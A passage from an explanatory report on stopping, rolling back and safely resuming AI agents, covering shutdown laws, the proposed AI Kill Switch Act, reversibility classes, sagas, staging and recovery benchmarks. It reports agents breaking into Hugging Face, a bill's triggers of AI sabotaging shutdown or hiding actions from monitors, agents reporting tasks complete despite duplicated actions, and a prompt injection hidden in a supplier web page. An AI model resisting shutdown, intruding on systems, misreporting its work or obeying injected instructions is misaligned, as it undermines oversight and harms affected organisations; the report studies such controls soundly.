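| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | The person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it, and the organisation using it must suspend it | The organisation has reason to consider that the system presents a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
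| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies can order a temporary suspension | A serious incident |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if it sees a risk. Neither article specifies what evidence is sufficient or when the system may run again. No public authority has the power to use the stop button, though regulators can take a dangerous system off the market by other routes. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, which is fairly close to what happened to Fable 5. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

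Korea has almost the opposite problem, because an agency there could order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. Korea's older act lets the head of any central agency demand an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Framework Act also funds research into how the older act's emergency shutdown might work.

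Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most clearly, but like the others, it doesn't specify what a safe halt requires or what should follow it.

Aviation has a better-developed procedure for restarting. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, which resembles a category 1 stop. It set no end date, and the agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An operator can likewise stop an agent on preliminary evidence but require proof of a fix before restarting it.

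### The AI Kill Switch Act and its critics

No US law specifically lets a public authority halt a running AI system, so the government relied on export controls in June. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill went to a House subcommittee. IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Congress had enacted neither bill by 4 October, when Perez completed his survey.

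The House bill is more modest than its name suggests. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to remain able to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures in proportion to the danger, but the company would carry them out. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operational records.

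An order would require a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The damage threshold is very late for a fault like the marketplace's, which at $20,000 a minute would take three and a half days to reach it. Anadolu lists no trigger that involves a user bypassing a model's safeguards, so the bill might not have covered the Fable 5 case.

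Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day in fines. That is a strong deterrent for a company at the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from the system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the fine is only about 15% of the revenue it would lose by switching the system off.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. Two events in 2026 support him. Withdrawing Fable 5 took hours, even though the government knew which company to call. During the attack on Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to call. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its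 own agents only four days later.

Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems. The June withdrawal makes that a reasonable fear, but it also shows that the government can force a stop without a dedicated law. The bill at least defines its triggers and requires a proportionate response, whereas the June directive came with no public explanation. Anthropic, which objected to that directive, said it would accept a government power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process.

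He also worries that companies will treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". Any safety rule can have that effect, but companies have published few commitments in this area that a legal minimum could weaken. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain promises to delay or withhold development or deployment, but no provision for halting a model that is already running.

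Other critics object to the idea of a universal switch. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that it is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Agents run on many models, including some that anyone can download and run, and no single company can switch them all off. IT Brew adds that shutting down a widely used model could disrupt critical services, and that it is unclear whether the software vendor or the customer should decide. Perez notes that the House bill doesn't cover the servers, processors or power supply, and doesn't specify the order in which a company should apply the measures.

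These objections are convincing against a single switch for all AI, but the House bill does not propose one. It requires large developers to keep the ability to restrict their own systems, and the objections are weaker against that. A developer needs this ability for its own emergencies, whether or not an official ever gives an order. That ability would not protect other organisations from an agent whose owner hasn't noticed the problem. Rebholz advises those organisations to control the agents they run and to block outside agents from their systems, using familiar methods such as attack detection.

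## How can an agent's actions be undone?

Once an agent has stopped, the operator may be able to roll a system back to an earlier state, which erases the effects of the agent's actions. If that isn't possible, the next best option is a compensating action, such as a refund, that offsets the original one. Some effects can't be erased or offset, and the only protection against those is to have somebody check the action before the agent takes it.

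### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes by what it takes to recover from them. The examples here use the café chain's purchasing agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the stock records | Act alone |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Editing a private draft of an order | Act, then notify someone |
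| Compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a delivery that the supplier will cancel for £10 | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can log in to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No method works | Emailing a customer list to a supplier | Never act alone |

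An action's class can change over time. Under Railway's 48-hour window, for example, a deletion can be restored on the first day but may be irreversible by the third.

An action counts as restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, for example, may provide the record but meet neither of the other conditions.

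Disclosure always fails the third condition. Most recovery methods restore something missing, but a leak removes nothing. The café chain still has its customer list, and now the supplier has it too. Deleting the email from the supplier's inbox would remove one copy, but somebody may already have read, saved or forwarded it, and the café chain can't check. The chain can sometimes make leaked information useless, for instance by changing a password, but it can't change a customer's home address.

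*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar classification but counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. That is reasonable for an email with the wrong delivery date, but not for one that contains a customer list, because a correction can't undo the disclosure. An action's class therefore depends on what the agent sends as well as on the tool it uses.

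Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether unsaved text comes back when somebody closes and reopens a browser tab. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain form but Safari did not, and all three lost text from a more elaborate editor.

This makes it hard to label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 of them with help from AI, labeling 333 "no effect" and 115 "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions. His 148 ratings matched the original labels in only 75 cases, and 67 of the others were more cautious. The hints that tool makers publish, such as "read-only" or "destructive", were no substitute, because they implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare and cannot express compensation.

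A rule that requires approval before every change can miss leaks, because even a read-only agent can disclose information. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Requiring approval before every change would have paused that action in 18 of the 29 runs. A stricter rule, which also required approval before the agent contacted an unapproved destination after reading data, would have paused it in all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. The improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The agents were not rerun with the rule, so its effect on their later behaviour is unknown.

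### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Rollback with a snapshot works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the harness copies the files or database that the agent may change.
2. The agent works on the live version.
3. If the task fails, the harness writes the copy back.
4. A person or an automatic test checks that the restored system works.

Restoring an earlier copy of the data is simple and reliable as long as nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. If both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

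Rolling back a database can also destroy later work. In another test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the new row. A check after a rollback should therefore confirm that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work has survived. The researchers designed these small tests to expose problems, so the results don't show how often rollback destroys work in practice.

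### Sagas

The saga comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, a database may make other users wait until the group is complete, which is impractical if that takes hours. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, so that other work can proceed between them. If the sequence can't finish, compensating transactions repair the effects of the steps already completed.

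For an agent, the steps are:

1. A developer divides the task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ.
2. The harness runs the steps in order and records what it will need to reverse them, such as an order number.
3. If step j fails, the harness runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ fails, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Compensating actions run in reverse sequence because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a shop should cancel a delivery before cancelling the order it refers to. A step that reports a failure may have partly succeeded, so the harness should check it before assuming that only the earlier steps need compensation.

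Outsiders can see a saga's unfinished work, which an ordinary transaction would hide. A customer may see a charge on Monday and the refund on Thursday, and may have overdrawn their account in between.

### Staging

With staging, the harness delays the effects so that there is less to undo:

1. The harness applies changes to the company's own records in a separate copy. It puts outgoing effects, such as emails and payments, in a queue and tells the agent that they are waiting.
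2. When the agent has finished, a set of rules or a person checks all the changes and queued effects together.
3. If they pass, the harness applies the changes to the live records and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

The main drawback of holding back messages is that the agent can't get replies to them. If a later step needs the supplier's confirmation number, the harness can't hold back the message that requests it. The live records may also change while the agent works on its copy, so the harness has to check for changes before it applies the agent's edits.

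### A failed order under each mechanism

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to turn accepted quotes into orders. For a table quoted at £400, the agent creates an order in the shop's database, charges the customer's card, emails the supplier to request the table, and then tries to delete the quote. The deletion fails because an employee has just locked the quote to correct its price to £700. The shop now needs to undo the sale.

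| Step | Snapshot and rollback | Saga | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the order | Erases the order | Cancels the order and keeps a record of it | Discards a draft that nobody else has seen |
| Charge £400 | Leaves the customer charged | Refunds £400, perhaps after a few days | Never charges the card |
| Email the supplier | Leaves the supplier with the request | Sends a second email to cancel | Never sends the email |
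| Delete the quote | Nothing to restore | Nothing to compensate | Leaves the quote as it was |

Rollback alone arguably makes things worse, because it erases the shop's record of the order and leaves the payment company with a £400 charge that matches nothing in the shop's database. The saga works if the supplier reads the second email in time, but if he has already cut the wood, the shop may have to pay for it.

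Staging gives the best result here, provided the check covers the state of the quote. The colleague could still lock the quote just after the check, so the harness should apply the changes to the shop's own records first and release the payment and the email only if those changes succeed.

Even without staging, the shop would do better to change the order of the steps. The chance that it will have to retract an email because a later step fails is:

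1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

where f is the chance that a step fails and m is the number of steps after the email. If 5% of steps fail, independently of each other, the shop has to retract about 14% of emails that it sends first, 5% of those it sends third and none that it sends last.

A better sequence is to save a copy of the quote, create the order, delete the quote, charge the card and then email the supplier. If the quote is locked and can't be deleted, the task now stops before the card is charged. If the bank declines the card, the harness cancels the order and restores the quote from the copy. The email comes last because the shop can refund a charge but can't unsend an email. Without the saved copy, deleting the quote would also be irreversible and would belong near the end.

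Some tasks don't allow this sequence. If the shop needs the supplier's agreement before it can charge the customer, it has to write to the supplier first, but it could ask him to reserve a table instead of placing a firm order.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't reduce the cost of reversing a compensable action once the agent has taken it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it helps operators see where they can make improvements. They can change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or move the irreversible steps later.

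### Research systems that undo or delay actions

Several experimental systems use these mechanisms. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents. A language model can lose track of details in a long conversation, so SagaLLM keeps a separate record of what each step changed, how to reverse it and which other steps depend on it. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM uses those dependencies to find which hotel and train bookings to cancel. Separate agents check the work at critical points.

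Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, such as arranging travel for a wedding and coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner. They report that it kept plans more consistent after disruptions than language models did on their own. However, a consistent plan does not guarantee a real refund, because a hotel may refuse to give one.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each repair and keeps a stack of the actions it takes. A score for the fault's severity determines whether the repair stays in place or an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack. This approach probably suits configuration settings, which have a known earlier value. But a single score can miss a new fault that the repair causes while fixing the measured one.

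*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) combines a saga with staging. A developer writes an adapter for each tool that labels the tool's effects. In the paper's holiday-booking example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately, because the software can cancel all three, sometimes for a fee. The software holds the confirmation email until the agent has finished and no earlier task is still working on the same bookings.

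The main test was a stress test that used GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated retail tasks, with an unrealistically high 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 0–7% for most of the alternatives, including a plain saga. However, a method that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work reached 53%, just one task fewer.

Atomix had a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This depends on developers labelling actions correctly, since Atomix would immediately send an email labelled reversible. Mohammadi and colleagues found that Atomix adds microseconds of processing time, which is negligible next to a typical tool call. They acknowledge that it can't ensure that two outside services both accept or both refuse. If a payment goes through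 and the email after it fails permanently, Atomix reports the half-finished result to the operator.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages the whole task and tracks where information came from. In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage, reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the support team. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal information from the key. Cordon can detect this because it checks the message together with the steps that produced it.

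Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect when nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm occurred, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover.

In the more informative rollback test, Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a widely used version-control tool, left stray files behind, and the task could never resume. With an extra clean-up command, the task could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

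The workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when every risky action was approved and 23.6 seconds when every one was rejected, because a rejection ended the task early. All 45 workflows contained a risk, so these times don't represent ordinary work well. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent completed about the same number correctly with and without Cordon.

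*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that analyse data. The agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, the software discards that attempt's changes and notes so that the mistake doesn't affect the next try. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over leading agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but this figure measures how well the agent analyses data, not how well it recovers from an incident. Discarding an attempt is also much easier when it has changed only the agent's own workspace.

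Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, tries to avoid the need for recovery. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It uses a list of tools and their inverses, which a person writes for each field. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating action scores less, and an action with an external effect that nobody can reverse scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or it finds no complete sequence.

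The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, running each combination of model and task type 150 times. POLAR made no extra calls to a language model. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but one of the stronger models lost 0.24 points on retail tasks. POLAR had blocked that model 150 times from processing returns, which customers often have good reason to request.

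It is also unclear whether searching for inverses helped. In a follow-up test on airline tasks, the full version of POLAR improved the score by 0.080 points, while a version with no usable inverses, which blocked nearly every change, improved it by 0.087. The gain could come just from stopping a weak agent from acting. Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach. By their figures, it raised the average score in 7 of the 18 combinations, though they don't claim to have reproduced SagaLLM itself.

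These systems would treat the furniture shop's email to its supplier quite differently:

| System | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| SagaLLM | It goes out immediately, and a cancellation follows if a later step fails |
| Atomix | It waits until the agent has finished and earlier conflicting tasks are complete |
| Cordon | It waits until the whole task has passed its checks |
| POLAR | It never goes out, because it has no inverse |

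### Are capable agents good at recovering?

An operator might expect an agent that is good at a task to be good at recovering when the task goes wrong. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, whose team overlaps with that of *The Verifier Tax*, tested this. They ran each task twice under the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault struck after an outside service had carried out an action but before the agent received confirmation. They then calculated:

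conditional recovery rate = runs that succeed both with and without the fault / runs that succeed without it

The recovery rates here exclude tasks that the agent couldn't do even without a fault. Without the fault, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs (2,406 of 2,880). With the fault, they recovered in 46.7% of those (1,124 of 2,406). Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of runs without the fault but recovered in only about 21% when the harness retried the failed action. Many retries repeated an action that had already worked.

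The results for individual tasks are better evidence that competence and recovery are separate abilities than the overall drop is, since any agent will do worse when something breaks. With simple retries, the Llama models renewed a customer's service agreement in all 80 runs without a fault, but never recovered when the fault occurred. They completed a change to a database's structure in only 48 of 80 runs, but recovered in about half of those, because the database rejected repeats of the same change.

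Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With simple retries, the two newer models recovered in 78% of cases if the fault came before the service had changed anything, compared with 21% if it came afterwards. On four tasks where the fault interrupted a change halfway, simple retries never worked. Checking the state of the service before retrying raised recovery to 26%, but all of those successes came from one task. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked the agent, which had no permitted way to remove it.

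Competence therefore predicted recovery poorly in these tests, and tool design seems to have mattered more. However, the main study used only 12 tasks, so the averages could be quite different with another selection. UndoBench also mostly measures how well agents continue after a fault, not how well they reverse what they have done. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints and sagas out of the comparison because an agent can't take a snapshot of an outside payment service, and the test gave agents no ready-made compensating actions.

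### Why undoing can fail in practice

By the time an operator discovers a mistake, other people and programs may have acted on it. If the café chain cancels a wrong order after its second agent has paid the invoice, the supplier still has the money. The chain also has to find and reverse everything that followed from the order.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system the task touches would record. The software in charge could then find all of a task's changes and reverse them, using snapshots where a system keeps old versions and compensating actions where it doesn't. The identifier would also help the software avoid undoing another agent's work. But this only works in systems that record the identifier, and a supplier's workshop probably won't record it.

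Deciding how much of a long task to undo is also hard. Zhai and colleagues suggest going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In simulated tasks where the user changed the instructions partway through, this worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The method relies on a language model to judge which earlier actions conflict, so a wrong judgment could leave a conflicting action in place.

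The compensating action itself may be wrong. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model in SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it sets up the workflow. A model that has misunderstood an action is likely to misunderstand how to reverse it. If the café chain's agent tries to correct its oat milk order by returning 40 cartons instead of 40 cases, the chain keeps the other 440 cartons.

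It is safer for a developer to write the compensating action along with the tool and to identify the order by the supplier's reference number. Cancelling the whole order by its number works even if the agent is wrong about what the order contains. The developer can also test the cancellation before deploying the agent. Compensation can still fail, for instance if the supplier refuses it, so a person needs a list of whatever remains unresolved.

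A backup is no use if the agent can destroy it. PocketOS, for example, thought an agent had destroyed its backup. A fault can also destroy recovery records. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a harness that kept its recovery records in the same running program as the agent's sessions. When a test introduced a fault, the harness lost every session the fault affected.

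Operators should keep backups and recovery records on a separate system, under credentials that the agent can't read. Cordon does part of this. It lets the agent's commands write only to a temporary copy of the workspace and stores its snapshots elsewhere. Operators also need to keep copies for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

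## How can interrupted work resume without being lost or repeated?

Suppose the marketplace's agent sends 10,000 payments to sellers, and in 2% of cases the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost. The harness reports a timeout, and the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply was lost. If it retries after every timeout, it pays 200 sellers twice. Since 2% of the second replies also get lost, it pays about four of them a third time.

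An agent that never retries will leave some payments unmade, because some timeouts are real failures. If another 1% of payments never reach the bank, it will leave 100 sellers unpaid. The error message doesn't help the agent identify these payments, because payments that went through but timed out produce the same one.

### Keys, checks, logs and checkpoints

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether the harness carries it out once or several times. Setting a seller's address is idempotent, but sending $900 isn't. An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat:

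1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for the payment, such as a long random number.
2. It sends the key along with the payment, and the bank stores the key and the result.
3. If the reply gets lost, the harness sends the same payment with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

This only works if the other service supports keys and keeps them for long enough. If a supplier deletes keys after 12 hours, its system will treat a retry the next day as a new order.

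Without a key, the harness can check the other system's records before it retries. If the payment appears in the bank's records, the harness marks it as complete, and if it is definitely absent, the harness sends it again. If the records are unclear, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends leaving the outcome marked as uncertain until the service provides evidence.

The harness also needs a durable log, which survives a crash. In the earlier example of a double payment, the agent sent $900 and recorded it two seconds later, so a stop in between left no trace. The harness should instead write down the payment and its key before sending anything, then add the bank's reference number when the reply arrives. After a restart, each entry tells it what to do:

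| What the log shows | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| No entry | Starts the payment normally |
| An intended payment and its result | Skips it |
| An intended payment but no result | Asks the bank, or resends with the same key |

Checkpoints extend this to whole tasks. *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the technology chief of Diagrid, which sells software in this area, describes a ten-step task that fails at step nine. With "durable execution", the software saves its progress after each step and resumes at step nine. Starting over would mean paying for the first eight steps' model calls again, and might repeat their effects. The checkpoint doesn't show whether step nine took effect before the failure, so that step still needs a key or a check.

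### How often do agents repeat an action?

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks the outcome before it retries and attaches a key to each request. An agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had to either activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished changes and conflicts at three levels, with a 35% chance of a timeout at the highest. They ran each combination 25 times, 300 runs in total.

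| Fault level | Customer task, runs with duplicates: blind retry / wrapper | Invoice task, runs with duplicates: blind retry / wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% / 0% | 32% / 0% |
| Medium | 44% / 16% | 52% / 16% |
| High | 72% / 20% | 76% / 20% |

Four of the six reductions were statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking or using keys, so the wrapper would probably help an ordinary agent less.

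A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Blind retries gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking first and retrying only if necessary gave 72% success and 28% duplicates, while checking and never retrying gave 80% and 20%. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance.

When a call fails partway, the wrapper has to compare every required field, because an invoice row, for example, may exist but lack its amount. Checking the final state can also miss a duplicate action. At the highest fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded at the customer task in every run but repeated an action in a fifth of them.

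*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 25,930 runs on nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents worked with six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment. Li counted duplicates using a record, hidden from the agents, of every action that took effect.

When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. But when the request was slow, taking effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of runs. An agent that timed out, checked the records after 40 seconds and found nothing would send the request again, and both requests would then go through.

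Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. If the first request never arrived, the agent has to send another one to finish the task. If the first request is still on its way, the agent sees exactly the same thing and also sends another. The exception is when the service guarantees a limit on the delay:

earliest safe check = time of the timeout + longest possible delay + lag in the records

If a supplier's system drops any request it hasn't processed within five minutes, and its order list is up to two minutes out of date, the harness can safely check at 9:07 on a request that timed out at 9:00. Few services publish such a limit. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that assumed a one-hour limit completed 84% of runs without a duplicate, taking an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. When every tool supported keys and the harness attached them, 94%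 of runs were completed without a duplicate, taking an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

In the standard set-up, only a few tools accepted keys. The next table shows how often four models, three strong and one weaker, produced duplicates before and after Li added keys to every tool that needed them.

| What went wrong | Keys on a few tools | Keys on every tool |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
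| The action took effect but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The request took effect after the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 7% |

In the last case the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check, so only a key sent with the first request can help. When the agents could attach keys, they did so in 98% of runs without being told to. UndoBench found a consistent result on different services, where adding keys to every service raised the recovery rate of two newer models from 33% to 97%.

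Some safeguards made matters worse. Many programming libraries automatically retry a failed request before the model sees the error. In Li's study, this reduced the share of runs in which the agent did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Letting agents check whether an action had gone through could also lead to repeats if the records were out of date. The strongest models repeated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, compared with 13% of those they could not look up. When they could not look an action up, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation.

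An operator can't rely on the agent to report a duplicated action. Li's main experiment had 1,279 runs with a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as complete. The instructions in these runs asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that request, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. The services were simulated and Li chose the faults, so these percentages don't predict how often real agents repeat an action.

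An agent with a high success rate on a test with injected faults may still repeat work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran 1,280 trials with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. In one part of the study, agents completed 79 of 80 runs with injected timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits, where the service rejects requests that arrive too quickly. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the difference is only four runs. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate one that reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

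The timeouts in ReliabilityBench returned an error without running the tool, so retrying was always the right response. An agent could therefore get full marks even if it would pay a seller twice when the first payment went through but the reply was lost.

### When a restarted agent makes a different request

Ordinary software that restarts from a checkpoint normally sends the same request again, but a language model may send a different one. Even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the words it generates.

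Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that sends $500 with a reference number it generated. The agent crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then retries with a new reference number, and the bank accepts a second transfer. In tests with a simulated bank, duplicate payments occurred in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that didn't. The tests used only one model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to that model.

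The harness should therefore create the key and keep it in the log, outside the agent's restored memory. In Li's tests, agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In the two cases where an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, the action happened twice.

Some systems instead calculate the key from the content of the request, as Sah and colleagues did in UndoBench. This works as long as the agent repeats the request exactly. If the café chain's restarted agent orders 36 cartons of oat milk instead of 40, the key changes and the supplier receives both orders. The method can also merge two identical orders that the agent placed on purpose. With a stored key, the supplier's system can detect a different quantity under the same key. The payment company Stripe, for example, rejects such a request, and the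 harness can then ask a person.

A key can't prevent a duplicate order if the restarted agent changes its plan. Suppose the first order went to one supplier, the reply got lost, and the agent now decides to buy from another. Each supplier sees only one order, so neither can detect the duplicate. To prevent it, the café chain's own log has to record the need, such as "oat milk for Tuesday", and the harness has to block further orders for it until somebody knows what happened to the first.

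Zheng and colleagues propose that, after a restart, a small model compare each request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the harness returns the recorded reply. If it differs, the harness blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built or tested this yet, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request.

### Do frameworks resume where they say they do?

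Most developers build on an agent framework, ready-made software that can save a run and resume it later. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them without using a language model, so any repeated work came from the framework. The three whose written promises he compares differ considerably:

| Framework | What the documentation promises | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
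| CrewAI | It resumes without repeating completed work | It repeated completed steps, including their outside effects |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | It may repeat work done before a pause, so developers must make that work safe to repeat | It repeated the work, as documented |
| LangGraph | It reuses the saved results of completed tasks | It did so after a pause, but repeated recorded work after a crash |

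These results apply to particular versions from 2026, and Khan had not yet released his code. A developer can run a similar test by killing the program just after a simulated payment, restarting it and counting the payments.

Restarting can also repeat an action that a human approved only once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. To prevent this, he has each process claim the approval in a shared record before it acts, so that only the first can proceed.

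A restored agent may also still hold an approval it has already used. If the receiving service only checks whether the approval is genuine, it may accept the same approval again. Zheng and colleagues found that having the service keep a list of used approvals prevented this, although they tried only two cases.

### When memory and the outside world disagree

Khan and Zheng's problems arise because a checkpoint covers only part of what the agent has changed. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent's state is spread over its conversation, files, databases and outside services, and that a later change of model or prompt makes an old record harder to replay. Suppose the café chain restores its systems to their state at 8:00, but the agent ordered milk and recorded a bread delivery at 9:00:

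| What the chain restores | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's memory | The agent doesn't remember the milk order and may place it again |
| Only the stock records | The agent remembers recording the bread, so it doesn't notice that the entry is gone |
| Both | The agent and the records agree, but the supplier is still preparing an order that neither contains |

The third case is easy to miss because the chain's own systems are consistent with each other. Before the agent can order again, the harness should fetch the supplier's open orders and compare them with a log that the chain has not rolled back. This is like reconciling a company's books with its bank statement.

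The saved conversation may itself contain the problem, such as the false belief that one unit of oat milk is a single carton, or the instruction that caused the incident. If an attacker hid that instruction in a supplier's web page, restoring the conversation also restores the attack. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that found five ways checkpoints and rollbacks went wrong in five frameworks, and demonstrated a double payment and unauthorised email forwarding.

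Starting a new conversation after an incident is therefore often safer than resuming the old one. The harness can give the agent the task, the completed steps and a list of unresolved orders, taken from the log and the supplier's records. It should also request new credentials and check that any spending approval is still valid, since a manager who approved an order on Monday may have bought the milk elsewhere by Wednesday. The new conversation loses some useful context, and the agent may have to repeat some reading and planning, which costs money but doesn't send a second payment.

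### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

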